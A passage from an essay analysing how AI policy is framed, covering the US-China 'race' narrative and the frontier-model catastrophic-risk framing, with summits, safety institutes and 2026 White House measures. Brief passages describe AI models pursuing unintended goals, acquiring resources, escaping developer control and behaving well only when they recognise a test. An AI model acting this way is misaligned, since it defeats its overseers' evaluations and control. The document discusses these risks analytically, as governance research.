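2. The contest will have a winner.
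3. Winning brings lasting power.
4. If one side holds back, the other gains.

One can accept some of these claims without the others. China and the United States also compete to sell cars, but nobody expects either to win the car industry for good. The race framing assumes a more valuable prize, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or the superintelligence that might follow. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the argument depends on AI being able to give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for a lead large enough to dominate the world.

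### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He expected AI to take over AI research and speed up progress sharply, as each generation of systems helped build a better one. He thought a country with a small lead when this began could soon have far better weapons than its rivals. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against racing but call this fear reasonable.

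Aschenbrenner also answered people worried about safety, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. This is probably the best argument for racing, since it takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar strategy that year, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from its rivals, and offer a share of the benefits to authoritarian countries that became democratic. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Amodei credited the strategy to a RAND draft.

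Other supporters are blunter. The investor Marc Andreessen, writing against safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had a large Pentagon contract, told President Trump in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement in January 2025 that "America Must Win the AI War". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

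### Objections to the premises

China may not be racing to build AGI. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target. The leaders mainly want AI to make the economy more productive. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, as Transformer notes, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their US rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

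This evidence can't rule out a secret programme, which would not appear in a five-year plan. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that China isn't racing "at any rate in public". China could also come close to the frontier without aiming for AGI, because its companies want to sell good models.

It is also unclear what would count as winning. A commentary for Australia's Lowy Institute predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and says there is "no race with a clear end point". The essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks people who favour racing what they would do after beating China by a year or two. Unless the winner used its lead to stop China from catching up, the lead would soon disappear. Aschenbrenner did have an answer, but Rendall and colleagues object that it assumes that China would not start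 a war to prevent an American victory, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable damage.

Whether winning the race brings lasting power depends largely on how fast AI improves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The United States also lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from an opponent with superintelligence. But past gaps are a poor guide to what would happen if AI began to improve itself very quickly, because a three-month lead might then matter more than a three-year lead does now.

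A country that holds back alone would probably help the other side, but that is not enough to decide whether to race. Suppose American officials value winning at 100, a Chinese victory at 20, losing control of AI at 0, and an agreement that both countries go slowly at 90. Suppose also that if both countries race, they are equally likely to win, and that the chance of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do. The table uses these invented numbers to show the average value to the United States of each combination of choices.

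| United States | China | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 95 | 80 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 90 | 90 |
| Races | Races | 57 | 48 |
| Holds back | Races | 19 | 16 |

If the risk is 5%, racing is better for the United States whatever China does. If China reasons the same way, both race and end up with 57 instead of 90, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 20%, racing while the other country holds back is worth less than keeping an agreement not to race, so neither side has a reason to cheat as long as it trusts the other to comply. So two officials with the same opinion of China can disagree about racing because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

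Trust would still be hard to establish. In a paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang, who bought the advertisement, recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red". They warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

### How the framing spread

In 2017 China's State Council announced a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from that plan. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think-tank CSIS soon sponsored an article that compared the contest to the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the story "was just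 being used as a sales pitch".

Academics objected almost at once. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, finished in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's new ambitions, but looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration instead. Their paper shared the best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

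Defence think-tanks had doubts too. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to electricity rather than to a weapon. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races but thought a face-off between the United States and China unlikely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) called the arms race narrative "a mistaken view of the risks from AI". So some of Washington's foreign-policy professionals had published reasoned objections to the framing before it became dominant.

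The National Security Commission on AI, which recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, gave the framing official backing. Its chairman was Schmidt, a former head of Google. In its report, the commission said that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". By then a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

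Companies brought the framing to Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses a series of Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and several senators then repeated the link. The senators may have believed this already, but the order in which people spoke fits the view that experts and executives supplied the argument.

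Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in May 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published as a book chapter in 2026. He argues, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs two competitors who are trying to win, he writes, but the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. American companies are racing mainly against one another, and many of the people who warn about China would profit from the policies they recommend. He thinks the story could still come true if China believes it and starts to race.

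Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the *Wire China* article and the research behind Transformer's account, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for part of their case. The evidence that China is not racing therefore comes from fewer independent sources than there are publications. But other specialists, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, also read China's plans as focused on the economy rather than AGI.

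### RAND's "common ground"

RAND now has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI and describes formal geopolitics more openly than most think-tanks do. RAND says that debates about powerful AI often involve disagreements over timelines, capabilities and risks, and that the centre is "establishing analytic common ground" that moves beyond arguments about definitions to real-world implications.

Common ground can be useful because a minister can't wait for researchers to agree on what AGI means. But the definition also affects the policy. If AGI means a system that does most office work, the government may mostly need to think about jobs and taxes, whereas a system that could disable another country's missiles sounds like a matter for the Pentagon. The centre already frames AGI as a geopolitical problem in its name.

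However, RAND has not insisted on one answer to that problem. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces papers from a joint project with RAND that weigh speed against caution and perception against reality. They include Fearon's sceptical essay and "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster" by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The contributors disagree about whether a race would be safe or winnable, but the collection's title makes the race its subject.

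### Deregulation and risk thresholds

Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, studies how the race framing is used to argue against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win. He cites OpenAI's warning to the White House in March 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off.

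Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation appreciably, and racing without rules makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. He argues that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, and that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. He expects deregulation to make a country less safe, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through AI systems that nobody can control.

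His case on innovation is the weakest of the three. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. Whether rules slow a company down presumably depends on what they require. A limit on exhaust fumes may push carmakers to build better engines, but that does not show how a month of compulsory testing would affect an AI company.

The Regulation Sacrifice has also failed to persuade the Senate in at least one important vote. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose the race to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

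*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), on military AI, by Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, discusses Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk from a nuclear power station should not exceed one death a year for every 10,000 people. This is a risk threshold, a level of risk above which somebody has to act. He thought engineers should calculate risks, and that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide which to accept.

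They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over this decision by appealing to an arms race and to existential risk. They say AI researchers also borrow terms such as "safety case", which in other industries means a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and apply them to much weaker evidence. They call this "safety revisionism" and think it could leave the armed forces with unreliable systems that an enemy could exploit.

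Starr is a good example because he developed his methods during a real arms race, but his limit was for civilian power stations. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, released large amounts of radioactive iodine early in the same race, so the Cold War also supports the view that racing lowers standards. Khlaaf and West show convincingly that nobody has agreed on risk thresholds for AI, but they give less evidence that talk of a race is the reason.

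### What foreign-policy experts expect

In the spring of 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think-tank in New York, asked experts how AI would change the world order by 2035. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 237 of them covering every section. CFR recruited by email from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave details about themselves, 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old. Only 39% considered themselves familiar with the technical side of AI. The survey is therefore a fairly good guide to the views of the American foreign-policy establishment, though a poor one to world opinion.

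Respondents placed their forecasts on scales from 0 to 100. One scale ran from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens of them. Forty-six per cent leaned towards two or three actors and 54% towards dozens, with only a tenth near the middle. Most of these experts therefore did not expect one or two countries to keep the technology to themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a race that has a permanent winner. Sixty-one per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to stay in control, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

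They agreed more about governance. More than 80% expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent. When asked what was most likely to drive a binding global agreement, if one were reached, more chose a deal between the United States and China than any other answer. In a separate summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call such a deal "a dim prospect".

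CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked which description would best fit the frontier of AI in 2035. The options were two kinds of American-Chinese duopoly, American dominance, Chinese dominance, a world of five or more leading actors, and "other". The questionnaire took for granted that the two countries were racing and that they wanted the same thing from AI, without asking respondents about either assumption.

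### How the framing does on the tests

The race framing nearly passes the first test, which is that officials state it without arguing for it. The National Security Commission on AI took more than 700 pages in 2021 to explain why the United States should worry about China. Four years later, the Trump administration stated in the first line of its AI Action Plan that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI" and went straight on to how to win.

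The framing also passes the second test, because many opponents argue within it. Anthropic wants strict limits on chip sales so that America wins, while Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". OpenAI's submission for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

Safety researchers also argue from rivalry with China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, examines the idea that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project rather than lose nearly all its power. If the United States backed down, the two countries might develop AI slowly and safely together, each still threatening to sabotage the other. This is an argument for caution, but it relies on rivalry to produce it. Even Abiri accepts national security as the standard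 for judging deregulation, and Khlaaf and West warn that lax standards could put the United States at a disadvantage against China. These writers may simply believe this, but it is also the kind of argument that officials in Washington listen to.

Others reject the framing altogether. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy runs a project to challenge it. The school's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) announces a collection of essays whose contributors include the military historian Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister. Abiri lists earlier academic critics, including Stefka Schmid and colleagues, who published in *Geopolitics*, a journal close to critical geopolitics, which this account draws on. Most of these critics work outside the American government.

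The framing survived the change of administration in 2025, so it passes the third test, but the definition of winning changed. For Biden's officials, winning meant reaching AGI first and using chip controls to slow China down. Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump's White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The race is what Maarten Hajer calls a storyline, and both camps can use it even though the first definition is a reason to keep chips from China and the second can be a reason to sell them.

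In Washington, the broad claim that America is competing with China over AI and must stay ahead is close to common sense. But Trump's own advisers have disputed the narrower claim that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others.

### Cooperation as a rival proposal

The main alternative to racing is for the two countries to manage the dangers of AI together. How officials treat this alternative is the best evidence for the fourth test. Some supporters propose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI or an international agency to regulate it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring these restrictions need, but think joint safety research could succeed even if the restrictions fail. Whichever country built superintelligence first would then have a better chance of knowing how to control it.

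Supporters can point to some common interests. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that governments increasingly worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. It concedes that the last is the most debated. Shared worries don't guarantee an agreement, since each government may think its rival is most likely to misuse AI.

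For some time, people in Washington mostly dismissed the proposal for international cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for it at a panel with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for Chinese propaganda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Yet in May Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

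By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump still framed AI as a race, declaring that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After the summit, Liang (2026) asked whether the leading technological powers could learn to compete and cooperate without permanent confrontation, in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*. China has its own reasons to prefer this to talk of a race, since it would benefit if the United States relaxed its chip controls.

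Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump opposed worldwide AI rules. Within a day, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported him saying that the two leaders wanted to work together on safety rules. These positions are compatible if he prefers a deal between two powers to a treaty among many. Cold War arms control also began between powers that intended to remain rivals.

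The two leaders also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Biden and Xi made a similar but narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in November 2024, so limited cooperation has continued under a new president. An official who proposed AI safety talks with China in late 2026 could cite the president in support, so the race framing fails the fourth test.

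## The framing of AI risk as catastrophe from frontier models

Two rival governments have little reason to discuss AI safety unless both believe that some AI is dangerous. Governments have been most receptive to the account in which the danger comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On this account, people could lose control of such a model, or terrorists and hostile states could use one to make weapons or attack computer networks. Policy should therefore focus on the few companies that build these models, and a model's capabilities should be tested before its public release.

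Supporters of this framing argue partly from expected deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who thinks extinction unlikely can still rank it above harms that happen every day. The result depends on the probability, which nobody has measured. At one in 100,000, the figure falls to 80,000. Supporters also want models tested before release, rather than relying only on lawsuits afterwards, because a court can order compensation for people rejected by a biased hiring program but can't undo an epidemic.

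Misuse is easier to accept as a danger than loss of control, because it only requires a model that gives expert help to somebody who already wants to do harm. The argument for loss of control is longer. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise it, more capable models will carry out longer series of actions towards a goal without supervision. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a model may try to acquire them whatever its purpose. Researchers have already trained simple systems that learned to pursue goals their designers didn't intend. If a very capable model learned such a goal, it could conflict with people's welfare. Critics dispute most of these steps, and the experiments with simple systems show that training can go wrong, but not how far a model would go to pursue an unintended goal.

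The framing supports four main prescriptions:

- Developers and outside testers should run model evaluations, which include tests for dangerous abilities such as helping a beginner make a pathogen.
- Companies should publish safety frameworks that commit them in advance to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability.
- Governments should set up safety institutes whose staff can test models themselves.
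- Developers should report serious incidents to the government. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Evaluators could test a model's biological abilities, for example, by asking two groups of students to plan a laboratory procedure, one with the model and the other with only a search engine. If the group with the model does much better, the company's framework might require it to filter the model's answers about biology before release. A safety institute could repeat the test, and an incident report would alert officials if the filter later failed. All of this depends on the evaluation being informative. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers doubt that observing behaviour is enough, because a model capable of deception might behave well only when it recognises a test.

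### From scepticism to Bletchley

Officials did not always find this framing persuasive. For *Global Policymakers and Catastrophic Risk*, published online in December 2021, Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams interviewed civil servants who worked on the governance of emerging technologies in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people in related roles in companies and civil society. Scepticism was one of the four main themes they found. The interviews covered catastrophic risk from new technology in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. But people who agree to be interviewed about catastrophe are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, which makes the scepticism more telling.

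The idea already had some official support in Britain. In one sentence of its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Two years later the prime minister held an international summit on the subject.

In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months. That May the Center for AI Safety declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because it did not recommend a policy, people who wanted to stop the development of frontier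 models could sign it along with those developing them.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the three company heads that same month and then invited governments to a summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but the summit's programme was mostly about frontier models.

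Britain announced a permanent AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own. While the American government was setting up its institute, Kamala Harris, then vice president, questioned whether safety meant only preventing catastrophe. In a speech in London that week, she asked whether a faulty algorithm that deprived an elderly man of his health insurance was not existential for him.

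In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and 96 experts helped write. It appeared in January 2025 and summarised the evidence without recommending policies. The experts agreed that models were getting better at tasks useful to attackers, but disagreed about loss of control, which some considered implausible and others likely.

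### Paris and the new names

The French government called the next summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice president, said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government complained that the text did too little about national security and global governance, an objection that did not reject the catastrophic framing.

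Days later, Britain's Labour government renamed its institute, founded under the Conservatives, the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced that it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told its staff to look for demonstrable risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

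The new names were only partly a defeat for AI safety, though many people saw them as one. Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept working on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. In Britain the change arguably brought the institute closer to the catastrophic framing, because the institute dropped harms ranked lower in that framing and kept teams studying how models might escape human control. The word "security" also made the work easier to defend to people who disliked regulation, much as presenting student loans as national defence had once made them easier for Congress to fund.

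By October 2026 the American centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name presumably follows from President Trump's order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Nick Bostrom had made "superintelligence" well known with a 2014 book about how such a system might destroy humanity, but the government adopted the word without his warning.

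### What "safety" covers

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have preferred governments to keep the term "AI safety" and broaden its meaning. They think many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but don't follow it in practice. Philosophers distinguish between a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and an operative concept, which explains what they actually do. On this account, the researchers' manifest concept of AI safety is broad, but their operative concept tends to exclude research on bias, privacy, misinformation, the use of artists' work without consent and the concentration of power in private hands.

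The boundaries of a field affect whom it hires, what its journals publish, and whom politicians regard as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore recommend that political discussions of AI safety include researchers who study social harms as well as those who study catastrophe.

Their evidence for a gap between definition and practice is a little weaker than they suggest. One definition they quote to support the broad conception comes from CSET, the Georgetown think-tank, and refers to "unintended behavior" in machine learning systems. A surveillance system that works exactly as the police intended could do great harm and still fall outside that definition. So some of the narrowness is already in researchers' own definitions of AI safety.

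The two groups also have a practical reason to work separately. Researchers who study whether models deceive their developers may learn little from those who study tenant screening, and fields usually split when their members stop needing one another's work. But this is a better reason to hold separate research conferences than for a government to consult only one of the groups.

### Three manifestos

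*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines whether descriptions of AI narrow the choice of policies. It divides the debate into three camps and compares one text from each. The text for existential risk is "The Problem" (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence. The text for accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, is Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). The third text is the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of AI to marginalised communities.

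Oldenburg and Papyshev analyze each text on the same four dimensions: what future it imagines, how it describes society and its values, what role it gives to science and technology, and how much people can still change. MIRI imagines a future in which a misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity unless governments build an "off switch". Andreessen foresees growth and abundance, with regulation as the main obstacle. DAIR wants communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse it.

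They differ just as much about who wins and loses. In MIRI's account, the governments or companies that control a superintelligence gain power for a while, but everyone loses if it escapes their control. Andreessen treats builders and entrepreneurs as the source of progress and dismisses many critics as Luddites or communists. DAIR thinks power should pass to the people technology has harmed.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps present the path of AI as more or less fixed, and that this leaves too little room for ordinary, pragmatic regulation. Their own evidence doesn't fit that conclusion very well. An off switch is only worth building if people can still choose to use it, and they point out that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable. Andreessen's manifesto fits better, although he would have little need to campaign for a future he was certain of.

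One text per camp is also a very small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer a snapshot, not the full range of views. MIRI is a particularly awkward choice for studying government policy, because most institutes and companies that test frontier models want to make them safer and then release them. Using a company's safety framework instead of MIRI's text would have turned up far less talk of stopping. The study also doesn't trace any text's influence on a law. For contrast, it cites Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act. A sample like that can at least show how common a framing was among the people who tried to influence that law.

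Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues more harshly, in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, that the catastrophic framing serves investors. The paper distinguishes ordinary hype, which makes promises that people can soon check, from "deep hype", which makes promises too far in the future for anyone to check. On this view, warnings about human survival help to keep money coming in, because an investor who claims to be protecting humanity can describe a risky bet as a moral duty. This might explain how a chief executive can warn of extinction and raise billions of dollars in the same year. It doesn't explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. The complaint that nobody can check the claims also applies much less to cyberattacks, especially since models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

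### The attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026 American officials publicly attacked the people who hold this framing. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) wrote "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects this and similar remarks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

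Effective altruism was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70% leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The officials may simply have disliked the movement, but the timing supports her reading, since Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had issued loud warnings about AI only days before. Altman is an odd representative of the movement, because board members with ties to it had tried to dismiss him in 2023.

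By the end of the same month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed an agreement with the White House that was in line with effective altruists' views. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. The companies thus voluntarily accepted the kind of audits that opponents of California's SB 53 had removed from that bill. The agreement has no legal force, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

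### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael was one of three other officials named to lead it with Clayton. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the three areas the report will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and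 accountability". These resemble the dangers in the catastrophic framing, which are cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. But "control" could also mean something more modest, such as deciding who has access to a model, and the published description doesn't make clear which is meant.

The task force also divided up the remaining work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Michael, who had called effective altruism dangerous, is now responsible for incident reporting, a measure AI safety researchers had been asking for. The leaders warned companies that delays in notifying the government "will not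 be tolerated", but according to the White House, the meeting did not discuss any new laws.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for safety controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January. How effective the audits are will depend largely on whom the companies hire and whether anybody outside sees the findings.

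Think-tanks were not prominent in the plan. Trump said the task force would approach consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Three days after the announcement, the Council on Foreign Relations published *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Nguyen accepted that the industry could regulate itself effectively, but argued that safety and public trust also required the government to be involved.

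### The tests for three audiences

The framing succeeds much more with some people than with others, so a single verdict would be misleading. "Specialists" here means people who work on AI risk in companies, institutes and universities.

| Test | Specialists | Legislators | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials or experts state it without arguing for it | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Opponents dispute only the details | No | Partly | No |
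| It survives a change of government | Yes | So far | The testing did, the description did not |
| People dismiss rival proposals without answering them | Partly | No | No |

Specialists who write safety frameworks for companies generally accept that frontier models could help people make weapons, but they still disagree about loss of control, as the International AI Safety Report shows. Some opponents reject the whole framing. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, and favours making society resilient over controlling models. Narayanan and Kapoor answered the framing at length and many safety researchers replied, so neither side simply dismissed the other. The AI safety field has paid less attention to research on bias, if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that it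 tends to define bias as a different subject. Specialists employed by the British and American institutes kept testing models after changes of government, though such changes are more a test of officials than of researchers.

Legislators have stated the framing most explicitly. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with weapons, commit certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evade its developer's control. The threshold of 50 casualties is far below extinction. The European code of practice for the largest models, which Bengio helped to draft, lists loss of control as a risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

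Congress has also adopted some of this framing. A Republican Congress used Section 1535 of the *FY2026 NDAA*, the annual defence act, to set up a Pentagon committee on the future of AI. Its tasks include examining controls that would let people override AI and analysing how adversaries might use artificial general intelligence. Its report is due by the end of January 2027. The lack of argument in a statute proves little, but legislators from the president's own party notably voted to study how to override AI.

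Some opponents in Congress, however, don't accept the framing. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, treated Biden's order as a pretext for restricting speech. The framing also hasn't kept legislators from addressing other harms, including harms to teenagers. In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and California passed one on companion chatbots.

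The White House uses almost none of the catastrophe framing, but it has adopted some of the policies that go with it. Its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by praising the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on developers. It does not contain the word "safety", and it explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Yet it sets up a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks, and lets the director of the NSA decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump's order makes this access voluntary, whereas Biden's required companies to hand over their test results. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a summary with the same title, mentions "evaluation frameworks"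 for advanced AI without justifying them.

An official can hold these positions consistently. Testers can check whether a model finds flaws in software, but not whether AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity. Lutnick's preference for "demonstrable" risks reflects this difference, and someone who regards talk of extinction as speculation may still want to know what a new model could do to a power station. The fourth test gives almost the opposite result here. When officials answered warnings about AI by attacking effective altruism, they treated the catastrophic framing as a position they could set aside without a reply, though Trump also argued that a slowdown would help China.

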